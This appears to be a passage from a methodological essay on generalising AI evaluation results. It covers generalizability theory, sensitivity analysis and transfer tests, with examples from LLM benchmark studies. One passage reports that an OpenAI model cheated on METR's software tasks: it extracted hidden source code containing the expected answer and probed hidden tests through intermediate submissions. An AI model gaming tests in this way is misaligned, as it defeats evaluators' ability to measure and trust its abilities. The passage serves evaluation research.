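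In *The generalizability crisis*, Yarkoni (2022) extended the criticism to most of psychology. He argued that researchers treat their participants as random but rarely do the same for stimuli, tasks or research sites, although they clearly mean to generalise over those too. This inflates false positives and leads them to draw sweeping conclusions that have little connection to the quantities they estimated. *We need to be braver about the generalizability crisis* (2022) accepts the concern but rejects the pessimism, and recommends gradual improvements such as meta-analysis, which combines results from many studies. Meta-analysis helps only if the studies vary the conditions being generalised over, so fifty studies of different models on the same benchmark can't show how results would differ on another benchmark.

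### Generalizability theory

Lee Cronbach and colleagues had already developed a way to handle several random factors at once, in a 1972 book on psychological measurement. *Generalizability theory* begins with a study in which every system meets every combination of the other factors. If the other factors are scaffold and benchmark, the score of one system in one cell is a sum:

score = overall average + system + scaffold + benchmark + system × scaffold + system × benchmark + scaffold × benchmark + residual

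Each term after the average has its own variance, called a *variance component*. The system component, for instance, measures how much systems differ when averaged over all scaffolds and benchmarks. The system-by-benchmark component measures how much a system's advantage changes from one benchmark to another. The residual contains the remaining variation, including chance differences between runs.

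Analysts estimate a component by comparing the observed variation with the variation that the other terms alone would produce. If average scores differ across scaffolds by more than noise and the interactions can explain, analysts attribute the excess to scaffolds. In practice, software estimates all the components together.

The components then go into a coefficient for comparing systems. If the evaluators use n₁ scaffolds and n₂ benchmarks, it is

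G = σ²(system) / [σ²(system) + σ²(system × scaffold)/n₁ + σ²(system × benchmark)/n₂ + σ²(residual)/(n₁ · n₂)]

G is close to 1 if repeating the study with new scaffolds and benchmarks would produce nearly the same differences between systems, and close to 0 if those differences come mostly from the choice of conditions.

The final step is a *decision study*, in which evaluators calculate G for designs they have not yet run. Suppose the variances are 1 for system, 1 for system by scaffold, 4 for system by benchmark and 4 for the residual. With four scaffolds and four benchmarks,

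G = 1 / (1 + 1/4 + 4/4 + 4/16) = 1/2.5 = 0.40

| Scaffolds | Benchmarks | Cells per system | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 4 | 64 | 0.47 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 0.64 |
| 8 | 36 | 288 | 0.80 |

Sampling sixteen scaffolds requires as many cells as sampling sixteen benchmarks but improves the comparison far less, because the large interaction is with benchmarks. With only four benchmarks, G could not exceed 0.50, however many scaffolds were sampled.

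G leaves out the main effects of scaffold and benchmark because a benchmark that lowers every score equally does not change the differences between systems. For a question about the scores themselves, such as whether a failure rate is below 5%, the error has to include those main effects. If their variances were 2 for scaffolds and 8 for benchmarks, with no interaction between the two, including them would lower the coefficient for the four-by-four design from 0.40 to 0.20.

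A high G also gives evaluators little information about one particular untested condition. Even if they know how hard a new scaffold and a new benchmark are in combination for systems in general, the system's result there will depart from its average by an amount with variance 1 + 4 + 4 = 9. The four-by-four design adds 1.5 because it estimates the average imperfectly, which makes the standard deviation of the prediction error 3.2. Quadrupling the number of benchmarks lowers it only to 3.1. Sampling more conditions improves the estimates of the average and of the spread around it, but evaluators still can't tell where in that spread the target condition will fall.

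### Decompositions of language-model results

Haase and colleagues asked 12 models for things to do with a plastic bottle, using ten prompts and collecting 100 responses for each pair of model and prompt. An automated scorer rated the originality of the ideas, and the researchers measured fluency by counting the ideas. The last row of the fluency column is the remainder after subtracting the three shares they report.

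| Source of variance | Originality | Fluency |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |
| Model × prompt | 12.1% | 10.8% |

Even with the same models, prompts and responses, there is no single answer to how much the prompt matters. The prompts hardly affected fluency, perhaps because none of them asked for more ideas.

We can use the originality figures for a decision study of our own. With 100 runs of a single prompt, G for comparing models is 40.9/(40.9 + 12.1 + 0.1), or 0.77. Five prompts with one run each give 0.90 with a twentieth as many responses. A model's rank on one prompt can be misleading. Grok 4.1 ranked first when the prompt called it the most creative person on the planet, but as low as eleventh on other prompts.

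In Messing's study of AILuminate, a safety benchmark, the choice of judge mattered most. Three language models judged 141 responses, under several wordings of the judging prompt. Differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance, their disagreements over particular responses for 16.7%, and their differing reactions to the wording for 12.4%. The wording alone accounted for less than 0.5%. That figure is not comparable with the 36.4% for originality, because Messing divides the variance of the final average, while Haase and colleagues divide the variance of single responses. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each would cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. A design with 120 times the original cost would reduce it by only another 5%. (The organisation that publishes AILuminate paid Messing's salary for the work.)

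Messing also shows that confidence intervals are too narrow when analysts ignore these components. On data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, 95% intervals from a single judge and prompt contained the average over all the judges and prompts less often as matches were added, and only 78% of the time with 2,000 matches. The published intervals for Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark of 89 command-line tasks, account only for variation between repeated runs of the same tasks. They don't overlap for four of the 16 pairs of models ranked next to each other. When Messing also accounted for the choice of tasks and for interactions between model and harness, the intervals overlapped for all 16 pairs.

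### The variances are uncertain too

A decision study is only as good as the variances in it, and a variance is hard to estimate from a few levels. If four scaffolds happen to be alike, an evaluator will conclude that scaffolds barely matter, and one odd scaffold among the four would suggest the opposite. Suppose the levels come from a normal distribution and there is no other noise. If the estimated variance is 1, the 95% interval for the true variance is as follows:

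| Levels sampled | Interval for the true variance |
|---|---|
| 4 | 0.32 to 13.9 |
| 5 | 0.36 to 8.3 |
| 10 | 0.47 to 3.3 |
| 16 | 0.55 to 2.4 |
| 50 | 0.70 to 1.6 |

More trials per level do not narrow these intervals. Haase and colleagues give a 95% interval of 35.8% to 37.1% for the prompts' share of originality, but they calculated it by resampling responses while keeping the same ten prompts. If the ten prompts are treated as a sample of possible prompts, the row for ten levels applies, and the share could be anywhere from about 21% to 66% with the other components held constant.

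Interactions are somewhat easier to estimate when there are many systems. The 15 independent contrasts in Gringras's study provide about as much information as 16 levels. But G also depends on the variance between systems, which Gringras estimated from only six models. The reported reliability coefficient was 0.251, with an interval from 0 to 0.879, so the ranking could be useless or good.

Hardy and Kim (2026), in *Knowledge without Wisdom*, give intervals that do allow for the number of levels. They had 16 models rate lesson transcripts from American primary schools on seven aspects of teaching, using several prompts, and compared the ratings with how much the pupils learned. They then estimated how much of the variance in the squared errors came from each factor. The median estimate for prompts was 2%, with a 95% interval from 0 to 58%. For the aspect of teaching it was 8%, with an interval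 from 1% to 62%. The interval for models was narrower, from 2% to 18%, and there were more models than prompts or aspects. Hardy and Kim take the wide interval for prompts as a sign that prompts are brittle and occasionally cause large errors. It could equally be wide because a handful of prompts is too few to show how much prompts in general matter.

When a factor has only four or five sampled levels, evaluators would often do better to treat it as fixed and report each level separately. They then can't generalise to untested levels, but the data could hardly have supported that anyway.

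### Conditions that nobody drew at random

The analysis so far assumes that the tested levels are a random sample from some population, which is rarely true of deployment contexts. Evaluators use the benchmarks that exist and the scaffolds they can install. Many scaffolds are partly based on one another, so sixteen of them may vary much less than sixteen independent draws would. A G of 0.64 therefore applies to a repeat of the study with more benchmarks of the same sort, and whether a hospital's own tasks are of that sort is a matter of judgement.

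Both recent users of the theory concede much of this. Hardy and Kim state that their estimates depend on the items, models and prompts they sampled, and that a wider set could change the sizes of the components. Messing recommends the method as a diagnostic tool rather than a mechanical rule. One of Messing's results shows how much the estimates can depend on which prompts are sampled. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, differences among four wordings of the prompt accounted for 2.7% of the variance. A fifth wording left out the instruction to answer with a letter, so many answers were cut off before the model gave one. Messing excluded it as a different task, but including it and counting those answers as wrong would have raised the share to 70%. A company that deployed a similarly careless prompt would get these cut-off answers, even though the first four wordings suggested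 that wording mattered little.

The objection is much weaker where evaluators can draw settings at random from a real list, such as a company's current customers. If a model's results vary widely across a few conditions that evaluators chose for convenience, nobody should assume they will be stable in new ones. Small variation is weaker evidence for stability than wide variation is against it, because the conditions may have been too similar. Evaluators can still use the calculations to decide whether the next thousand trials should go to new prompts, new judges or new tasks.

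*Observing effects in various contexts won’t give us general psychological theories* (2021), another reply to Yarkoni, questions whether sampling is the right approach. It argues that researchers generalise using a theory of what different cases have in common, and that past behaviour is an especially poor guide in psychology because people behave differently once they know more. Gringras's map-reduce result supports the first point. The average drop in safe answers poorly predicts the drop with another scaffold. But an evaluator who knows that missing answer options caused much of the drop can check, before running any trials, whether a new scaffold passes the options on.

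## What does sensitivity analysis add?

Variance components show how widely results spread across a sample of conditions. Researchers use sensitivity analysis to measure how much a result depends on one thing, such as an experimental factor, an assumption behind a prediction or a choice in the analysis.

The term "sensitivity analysis" is used for several different calculations. *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False* (Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues, 2017) reserves it for dividing the uncertainty in a result among its sources, and calls measuring the total uncertainty "uncertainty analysis". Of the 280 highly cited papers on sensitivity analysis it reviewed, 24 contained only uncertainty analysis. Economists often use "sensitivity analysis" for checking whether a conclusion holds when the method changes, and medical statisticians use it for checking whether a conclusion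 holds when an assumption fails.

### Dividing the variation among factors

In the completed four-cell example, regime A misbehaves in 2% of trials in context X and 4% in context Y, and regime B in 10% and 30%. Suppose that both regimes and both contexts are equally common and vary independently. The average rate is 11.5%, and the variance of the four rates, in squared percentage points, is

[(2 − 11.5)² + (4 − 11.5)² + (10 − 11.5)² + (30 − 11.5)²] / 4 = 122.75

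Regime A averages 3% and regime B 20%, each 8.5 points from the overall average, so regime contributes 8.5² = 72.25. The contexts average 6% and 17%, each 5.5 points away, so context contributes 5.5² = 30.25. The remaining 20.25 comes from the interaction.

Dividing by the total variance gives the *Sobol indices*, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol. Regime accounts for 59% of the variance, context for 25% and their interaction for 16%. A factor's *first-order index* is its own share, 0.59 for regime and 0.25 for context. Its *total index* also includes every interaction it takes part in, which makes 0.75 for regime and 0.41 for context. The total indices add up to more than 1 because both include the interaction. Hart and Gremaud (2018), in *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to marginal distribution uncertainty*, give the general formulas for an outcome f and a factor Xₖ:

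first-order index = Var(E[f | Xₖ]) / Var(f)

total index = E[Var(f | all factors except Xₖ)] / Var(f)

A factor's first-order index is the share of the variance in the outcome that would disappear, on average, if we learned that factor's level. Its total index is the share that would remain, on average, if we knew the levels of all the other factors. If the total index is close to zero, evaluators can fix the factor at any level within the range they studied. A low first-order index does not justify this, because the factor may still affect the outcome through interactions with other factors.

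Llama 4 Maverick's results in the scaffold study illustrate the difference. Gringras reports that the choice of scaffold explained only 0.1% of the variance in Llama's results, which corresponds to a first-order index. Yet within each benchmark, Llama's safety rate differed by 13.6 points on average between its best and worst setups. Map-reduce raised its score by 18.8 points on sycophancy but by only 0.9 points overall, so losses elsewhere must have offset most of that gain. Scaffold can also have a large overall effect but explain little of the variance when the outcome is a single safe or unsafe answer, because answers differ so much from question to question. For Claude Opus 4.6, scaffold explained only 2.5% of the variance, even though the model's score fell by 15.5 points with map-reduce.

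Sobol indices also depend on which conditions the analyst includes, how common each one is and the scale of the outcome:

| What goes into the calculation | Regime | Context | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| The four cells, equally common | 59% | 25% | 16% |
| The same, with 90% of systems from regime A | 70% | 10% | 20% |
| The same, with 90% of systems from regime B | 22% | 71% | 6% |
| The four cells, equally common, in log-odds | 78% | 20% | 2% |
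| A third, equally common context, with rates of 30% and 60% | 28% | 66% | 6% |

The four original rates are the same in every row, but context overtakes regime in two rows. *Robustness of the Sobol' indices to distributional uncertainty* (2018) cites earlier work in which changing the input distributions also altered the order of the indices. Hart and Gremaud note that analysts usually have to choose how common each level is from limited knowledge. Their method reweights the runs an analyst already has to find the changes in these frequencies that would alter the indices most. Reweighting cannot produce the last row of the table, which would require new trials in the third context.

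### Screening many factors

Calculating Sobol indices directly takes many runs. The scheme that Hart and Gremaud describe needs (k + 2) · N evaluations for k factors and N random samples. With twelve factors and 1,000 samples, that is 14,000 evaluations. For an AI system, each evaluation would mean estimating a failure rate, which requires many trials.

Analysts can reduce the number of runs needed with an *emulator*, a statistical model that they fit to a limited number of runs and then use in place of the real system. In *A Review and Comparison of Different Sensitivity Analysis Techniques in Practice*, Francom and Nachtsheim (2025) fitted an emulator to 1,000 runs of a ten-input computer model of the strength of materials and got about the same indices as from two million runs of the model itself. The UK AI Security Institute's logistic regression could also serve as an emulator, but because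 it leaves out interactions, indices calculated from it in log-odds would show no interactions even if they were present in the language models' behaviour.

*Morris screening*, which the statistician Max Morris published in 1991, needs far fewer runs than a full factorial. The evaluator starts from a random cell and changes one factor at a time, without undoing earlier changes, until every factor has changed once. Each step gives one *elementary effect*, the change in the outcome divided by the size of the step. For k factors, this takes k + 1 cells. The evaluator then repeats the procedure from other random starting points. With twelve two-level factors and ten starting points, Morris screening requires 130 cells, and a full factorial requires 4,096.

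Only one factor changes at each step, but the others are at different levels each time, so the evaluator sees each factor's effect in several settings. The ordinary one-at-a-time method always returns to the same baseline. According to Saltelli and colleagues, this method leaves more than 99% of the space of possible combinations unexplored when there are ten factors, yet about a third of the papers they reviewed used it.

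The evaluator summarises each factor's elementary effects by their average size and their spread. In the four-cell example, moving to context Y adds 2 points under regime A and 20 under regime B, and this wide spread is a sign of the interaction between context and regime. The average should use absolute values so that opposite effects don't cancel out. Map-reduce's opposite effects on Opus and Llama in the sycophancy test average only +1.0 points with their signs but 17.8 without them. *Mathematical modeling and sensitivity analysis of hypoxia-activated drugs* (2025) uses this unsigned average, with Morris screening chosen over Sobol indices because it needed less computation.

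On Francom and Nachtsheim's ten-input model, 44 runs were enough to pick out the three inputs with the largest Sobol indices. But a wide spread in an input's measured effects can come from an interaction or a curved response, and the method can't distinguish the two. With language models, the measured rates also vary by chance. With 100 trials per cell and a rate of about 10%, a factor with no effect will still show an average unsigned change of about 3.4 points. Evaluators therefore need enough trials per cell to separate small effects from noise, and they learn nothing about factors they never varied.

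### How wrong an assumption can be

Earlier, reweighting the tested tasks gave a predicted failure rate of 5.9% in deployment. This prediction relied on the invariance assumption that short tasks would still fail 1% of the time and long tasks 8%. The test results cannot confirm this assumption, but evaluators can calculate the *tipping point*, which is how wrong the assumption would have to be to change their decision.

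Dahabreh, Robins and colleagues (2019), in *Sensitivity analysis using bias functions for studies extending inferences*, provide the method. They define a "bias function" as the difference in average outcome between similar people in the trial and in the target population, and subtract its average from the reweighted estimate. For the task example, let δ be the number of percentage points by which a kind of task fails more often in deployment than in testing. Then

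deployment failure rate = 5.9% + 0.3 · δ(short) + 0.7 · δ(long)

If the company's limit is 15%, the tipping point depends on which tasks get worse:

| Assumed change in deployment | Tipping point | Short tasks | Long tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both kinds fail more often by the same number of points | 9.1 points | 10.1% | 17.1% |
| Only long tasks fail more often | 13 points | 1% | 21% |
| The odds of failure rise by the same factor | 2.9 times | 2.9% | 20.2% |

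These figures don't include sampling error. The 95% interval around the prediction had an upper limit of 8.5%, so an evaluator who wants the whole interval to stay below 15% can allow a common rise of only 6.5 percentage points.

Medical researchers use a similar calculation when patients drop out of a trial. *A pragmatic workflow for handling missing PROM data in registry studies* describes how they assume that the missing patients did worse than expected by some amount, and increase that amount until the conclusion changes. They then judge whether a difference that large is plausible. *Statistical analysis plan for the COMPARE trial*, for a study of speech therapy, commits its researchers to calling the result equivocal if a plausible difference would overturn it. Researchers often don't explain the amounts they choose. *A review of the use of controlled multiple imputation* found nine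 trials that had shifted missing outcomes in this way, and only two gave any reason for the size of the shift.

AI evaluators can compare the tipping point with changes that others have measured. Map-reduce lowered the scores of two of Gringras's six models by about 15 points, so a margin of 9.1 points may not be enough if deployment involves a new scaffold. The comparison is rough because Gringras measured safe answers rather than task failures. Evaluators should also decide which changes are plausible before they see the tipping point. Saltelli and colleagues cite a warning that modellers may adjust the uncertainty in their inputs until the output falls in a more desirable range.

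A more specific assumption can give a firmer answer. Dahabreh and colleagues mention an older method for cases where one known variable, recorded in the trial but not in the target population, explains the whole difference between them. For an AI system, that variable could be the number of steps in a task. In the earlier example, the system failed 0.5% of tasks with few steps and 10.5% of tasks with many. If nothing else affects failure, the deployment rate cannot exceed 10.5%, so it would stay below 15% even if the estimated mix of tasks were wrong. This limit may not hold if deployment also changes how often the system fails on tasks with many steps.

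A tipping point gives the size of the change that would matter, but not how likely that change is. The formula also covers only the kinds of task in the trials.

### Splitting a gap between assumptions

When evaluators have results from both a benchmark and actual use, they can try to work out which failed assumptions caused the difference. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, did this with data from a randomised trial in which people used language models for medical advice. They started from the benchmark's conditions and relaxed its assumptions one after another:

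| Condition | Correct diagnoses | Drop |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors write the query, and the model answers once | 95% | – |
| Patients write the query, and the model answers once | 83% | 12 points |
| Patients and the model have a conversation | 64% | 19 points |
| Real users decide for themselves after the conversation | 34% | 30 points |

Raman and colleagues call the assumptions behind the first two drops *task assumptions*, because evaluators can test them with conversation records. The assumption behind the last drop is an *outcome assumption*, because testing it requires data on what people do after the conversation. The task assumptions account for 31 of the 61 points, so the researchers conclude that better benchmarks could close only about half the gap and that closing the rest requires studies with people.

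Raman and colleagues propose that benchmark designers publish a "BenchmarkCard" listing the benchmark's assumptions, such as those about who wrote the questions and whether the model's answer counts as the final decision. A hospital could then check which assumptions hold for its own patients. It would first test the task assumptions on a sample of real queries, then use behavioural studies or randomised trials to test the most important outcome assumptions. Raman and colleagues have not yet tested whether the cards improve decisions.

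The size of each drop depends on the order in which the assumptions are relaxed. The same happens in the four-cell example, where the rate rises by 28 points from regime A in context X to regime B in context Y. Changing the regime first adds 8 points, and then changing the context adds 20. Changing the context first adds 2 points, and then changing the regime adds 26. Each factor's contribution differs by 18 points between the two orders, which equals the interaction contrast.

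One solution is to average each factor's contribution over all possible orders, which gives 17 points for regime and 11 for context. Francom and Nachtsheim describe these averages, called *Shapley values*, as a way of sharing interactions fairly among the inputs. But someone about to retrain a model that runs in context Y needs the 26-point figure, not the average of 17.

Raman and colleagues acknowledge that the individual contributions depend on the order and treat them as a rough ranking. They report no result for doctor-written queries in a conversation, which would show how much the 12 and 19 points change when the order is reversed. They say the 31-point total for the task assumptions is the same in either order, but this is guaranteed only if the users' decisions come last. If users had made their own decisions from the start, using answers to the doctors' queries, the split between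 task and outcome assumptions might have differed.

The last 30 points are also what remains after subtracting the other drops, so they include the effect of any difference that nobody listed. The split applies to only one outcome in one trial. When the task was to choose between options such as self-care and hospital, accuracy fell only from 56% to 44%. Raman and colleagues caution that their numbers may not generalise, so a hospital with different patients would need its own measurements.

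### How much the analyst's choices matter

After the trials, analysts have to decide which ones to exclude, how to score the rest and which statistical model to fit. To make a *specification curve*, they list the reasonable options for each decision, run the analysis with every combination and plot the estimates from lowest to highest. For example, three exclusion rules, two scoring methods and two statistical models make twelve analyses. Marks under each estimate show which options produced it. If the estimates fall into two separate groups, the marks may show that the two groups used different scoring methods.

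Agreement among twelve estimates is weaker evidence than twelve independent confirmations would be, because the estimates all use the same trials and may share a mistaken assumption. In the four-cell example, a specification curve of the four predictions for the blank cell would have shown that the choice of rule mattered. It would still have missed the actual rate of 30%, because every rule assumed that, on some scale, the context had the same effect on both regimes.

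A single scoring decision can matter more than the sampling error in a study. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that tests AI systems, tried to measure the 50% *time horizon* of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a set of software tasks. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and the 50% time horizon is the length at which the model completes half of the tasks. METR detected cheating more often than with any other public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

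| How METR scored cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | – |

The right way to score cheating attempts depends on what the number is for. If it is meant to measure what the model can do without cheating, counting every cheating attempt as a failure may be too strict, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly. Counting them all as successes assumes it would have solved every one. Discarding them assumes the model would have done as well on those tasks as on others of the same length. Discarding them also left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that are most informative about a high time horizon, which helps explain the very wide interval.

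METR could narrow the range by measuring how often the model solves the same tasks when it cannot cheat. Recalculating the existing results in more ways would not provide that information. METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It used other evidence, including benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI capabilities, to judge that the model was not far ahead of others. It also believes that scaffold prompts and the exact wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats, so the gap between the three figures could be larger or smaller in another deployment context.

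## How is transfer to a new condition tested?

Evaluators can check how well a method predicts new conditions by hiding all the results from a condition they have already tested, predicting them from the other conditions and measuring the error. A *leave-one-condition-out* test does this for each condition in turn. The error means little by itself, so evaluators should compare it with the error of a simple baseline, such as assuming that nothing changes, and the error of a predictor fitted on some of the hidden condition's own trials. The latter shows how much error would remain even with data from that condition.

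We can run such a test on Gringras's scaffold results. Suppose an evaluator knows how safe a model's answers are in direct use and wants to predict the change with map-reduce from the average change in the other five models. The models other than Claude Opus 4.6 lost 5.3 points on average, but Opus lost 15.5, so the error for Opus is 10.2 points. Over all six models, the average errors are:

| Prediction for the hidden model | Average error |
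|---|---|
| Map-reduce changes nothing | 7.6 points |
| The average change in the other five models | 6.7 points |
| The change in half of the hidden model's own answers | about 2 points |

The last figure is the sampling error, calculated by treating the answers as independent. Predictions based on how five models responded to map-reduce were barely better than assuming no change.

Many analysts instead pool all the trials, hide a random subset and predict it from the rest. Here, the error would be about 2 points, because the test involves no new condition and the predictor would already have other answers from the same model in the same scaffold. With ten times as many answers, this error would fall to about 0.6 points, while the error for a hidden model would stay close to 6.7, because that error comes mostly from real differences between models.

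The choice of what to hide can also change which predictor looks best. *The Transfer Performance of Economic Models* (Andrews, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2022) compared four methods for predicting how people value lotteries. The data came from 44 groups of participants, who stated the guaranteed sum they considered as good as a given lottery. Two of the methods came from economic theory and had one to four adjustable numbers. The other two were general machine-learning methods, including a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

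When the researchers trained and tested within the same group, each machine-learning method had lower errors than the two main economic models in 38 of the 44 groups. The margin was small. Cumulative prospect theory, the better economic model, had on average 1.06 times the random forest's error. The researchers then trained each method on one group, tested it on another, and divided its error by the lowest error any method achieved when fitted to the new group. Across the middle 90% of pairs of groups, this ratio ranged from 1.02 to 2.62 for prospect theory and from 1.02 to 6.42 for the random forest.

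In 30 of the groups, people had valued almost exactly the same lotteries, and all the methods transferred about equally well among those groups. The machine-learning methods did worse when the new group had valued different lotteries. For example, suppose a predictor has seen only that people valued an even chance of $10 or nothing at $3, and must now value a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise. A decision tree trained on that one case still predicts $3, whereas expected utility theory predicts nearly $11 because it specifies how the value depends on the prizes.

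### The same decision in different words

In *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models*, Dong, Kunievsky and Evans (2026) applied a test of this kind to language models. They used seven decision tasks from experimental economics and wrote 40 alternative descriptions of each, mostly with ChatGPT's help. The descriptions change the story but keep the available choices and the payoffs. In the dictator game, for example, the model has a sum of money and decides how much to give to an anonymous recipient. In one description the money is a surprise performance bonus, and in another it is left over from a research project.

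For each description, the researchers drew the sums of money and other payoff numbers at random and recorded the model's choices. They fitted two linear regressions that predict the choice from the payoff numbers alone. The *source-trained* predictor used pooled data from several descriptions. The *target-trained* predictor used 70% of the data from one description outside that pool. The researchers tested both predictors on the remaining 30%. If the model responds only to payoffs, the two should agree, apart from sampling error. The researchers repeated this for many random choices of source and target descriptions.

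Their main measure is the *total variation distance*. Let P be the joint distribution of the source-trained predictions and the model's actual choices in the target description, and Q the same with the target-trained predictions. Then

TV(P, Q) = the largest possible value of |average of f under P − average of f under Q|

where f can be any score between 0 and 1 calculated from a prediction and a choice. For instance, f could be 1 when the prediction is within $50 of the choice and 0 otherwise. A distance of 0.35 would then mean that the share of predictions within $50 differs by at most 35 percentage points between the two predictors. The same limit holds for every other score of this type, so the distance is a worst-case bound. To estimate it, the researchers sorted the predictions into up to 20 bins, calculated how often each combination of bin and choice occurred under P and under Q,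 and took half the sum of the absolute differences.

Over four models, the average distance was 0.349. It was 0.308 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.325 for GPT-4.1 nano, 0.328 for Llama 3.1 70B and 0.437 for Gemma 3 12B. The tasks differed much more than the models did. The last column gives the effect of *chain of thought*, an instruction to reason step by step before answering:

| Task | What the model decides | Average distance | Change with chain of thought |
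|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery choice | Which of two lotteries to take | 0.052 | −0.048 |
| Beauty contest | A number, to come closest to a given multiple of everyone's average | about 0.200 | −0.010 |
| Normal form | One of two moves in a game with a stated payoff table | about 0.200 | −0.265 |
| Public goods | How much to pay into a shared pool | 0.464 | −0.067 |
| Ultimatum | How much to offer someone who can reject the split | 0.480 | +0.093 |
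| Dictator | How much to give away | 0.525 | +0.012 |
| Trust | How much to send to a partner, who receives a multiple of it and may return some | 0.525 | −0.044 |

Chain of thought lowered the average distance from 0.373 to 0.326, but its effect varied by model and task. For Gemma, it lowered the distance by 0.611 in the normal-form games and raised it by 0.121 in the dictator game. For GPT-4.1 nano, it raised the distance by 0.206 in the ultimatum game. The researchers suggest that reasoning can lead a model to focus either on the payoffs or on ideas of fairness that the story evokes.

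The study also tested DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, and found distances of 0.049 for lotteries, 0.129 for the beauty contest and 0.049 for the normal-form games. These are close to the best results among the other models in each task, but the other models also had their lowest distances on these three tasks. The study has no DeepSeek-R1 results for the four tasks about sharing and cooperation, where the descriptions mattered most. All five models were more than a year old when the study appeared, so newer ones may differ.

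Dong and colleagues also compared the two predictors by root mean squared error, a standard measure of the typical size of an error. Despite the average distance of 0.349, the source-trained predictor's error was only about 3% larger without chain of thought and 1% larger with it. The two measures can differ this much because predictions of $300 and $310 may fall into different bins and count fully towards the distance, but a $10 difference hardly changes the typical error if the model's choices vary by hundreds of dollars anyway.

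More flexible predictors gave larger distances, up to 0.611 for a random forest, though their typical errors still rose by only about 2%. The researchers take this as a sign that flexible predictors often reveal more of the difference between descriptions. But flexible predictors also vary more from sample to sample, so even two random samples from the same description would be some distance apart. Evaluators should first measure the distance between two such samples, to learn its value when the description hasn't changed.

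A simpler check confirms that the stories had some influence. When the researchers added which description the model had read to a regression on the payoffs, the regression explained another 7.6% of the variation in held-out choices made without chain of thought, and another 3.4% in those made with it.

### Does alignment imply portability?

Dong and colleagues call behaviour *portable* if it depends on a situation only through the features that matter to the person judging it. They prove that an aligned system must be portable, assuming that the person's utility depends only on the payoff-relevant features, x, and not on the rest of the description, z, and that each x has exactly one best way to act, B(x). An aligned system always follows B(x), so it acts the same way under every description with the same x. If a system's behaviour changes when only z changes, it must be acting suboptimally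 under at least one of the descriptions.

The proof fails if two actions are equally good. Suppose two hotels suit a traveller equally well, and an assistant books the first when the request mentions a conference and the second when it mentions a meeting. Its behaviour depends on an irrelevant word, but the traveller loses nothing. The paper's appendix acknowledges this exception and notes that such a system can still achieve the highest possible utility.

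The assumption that there is a single best way to act is a strong one. A "way to act" here means a set of probabilities for the possible actions, and its expected utility is the average of the actions' utilities, weighted by those probabilities. If mixing two actions were optimal, each alone would be just as good, so the optimum would not be unique. A unique optimum therefore always means taking one action with certainty, if the system is free to choose any probabilities. A unique optimum is plausible for a choice between two lotteries with very different expected payoffs. It is much less plausible for the dictator game, where few people would insist that exactly one gift is right.

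The first assumption is also doubtful in the social tasks. A reasonable person might want to share leftover research money more generously than a personal bonus, even when the sums are the same. The best action then depends on the description, and a model that responds to it may be doing what that person wants. This could partly explain why the social tasks had the largest distances. The study shows that the models' behaviour depended on the story, but whether that counts as misalignment depends on what the person judging it cares about.

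A model can be portable without being aligned. For example, a model that gives away nothing under every description is perfectly portable, even if its user wants it to give something. The researchers point out that a regression may also be too crude to detect that a model's behaviour depends on the description.

### An interval for the next condition

Past results can also give a range for a new condition. The calculation requires *exchangeability*, which means that the order of the conditions carries no information, so any of them could equally well have been the new one. Suppose evaluators have results from n conditions and then test one more. As with the 51 customer settings earlier, the new result has a 1 in n + 1 chance of being the highest. It has the same chance of being the lowest, so

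P(new result lies between the lowest and highest earlier ones) = (n − 1)/(n + 1)

If a new condition is exchangeable with n tested conditions, its result will fall within the range of their results with probability (n − 1)/(n + 1), whatever the shape of the distribution. That probability is 80% with nine tested conditions and 95% with 39. In Gringras's study, the changes with map-reduce ranged from −15.5 to +0.9 points across six models. The change for a seventh model, if exchangeable with those six, would fall in that range with a probability of 5/7, or 71%.

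Andrews and colleagues extend the argument to the errors of a fitted predictor. They fit it on r of the n conditions, test it on one of the others, repeat this for every possible choice and pool the errors. Let τ be a fraction such as 0.95. The interval from the (1 − τ) quantile to the τ quantile of the pooled errors contains the error in a new condition with a probability of at least

2τ · (n − r)/(n + 1) − 1

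With r = 0 and τ = 1, this is the earlier formula. With 44 groups, one of them used for fitting, and τ = 0.95, it gives 81%. Fitting lowers the guarantee a lot when there are few conditions. With nine conditions and one used for fitting, even the full range of pooled errors has a guarantee of only 60%.

Exchangeability fails if evaluators chose conditions that are easier or more convenient than those they want to predict. Andrews and colleagues allow for this by assuming that each kind of condition is at most Γ times, and at least 1/Γ times, as common in the target population as in the tested one. With n tested conditions, the probability that a new result falls between the lowest and highest earlier results is then at least (n − Γ²)/(n + Γ²). If Γ is 2, this guarantee falls from 95% to 81% for 39 conditions, and from 80% to 38% for nine. No value of Γ is large enough if the target population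 includes kinds of condition that could never have appeared in testing.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as one condition. If evaluators test 39 wordings of one customer's system prompt, the interval applies to a 40th wording for that customer. To cover a new customer, they need results from many customers. Andrews and colleagues also had to choose what to count as one unit, because 30 of their 44 groups came from a single paper. When they repeated the analysis with each of the 14 papers as one unit, the machine-learning methods still transferred worse.

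A planned change, such as retraining a model, usually breaks exchangeability between the conditions before and after it. Andrews and colleagues suggest treating each past change as one unit, made up of the data before it and the outcome after it. A developer with records of nine comparable retrainings could calculate the prediction error for each. If the tenth retraining is of the same sort, its prediction error has an 80% probability of falling within the range of the first nine.

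### Predicting a model's other benchmark scores

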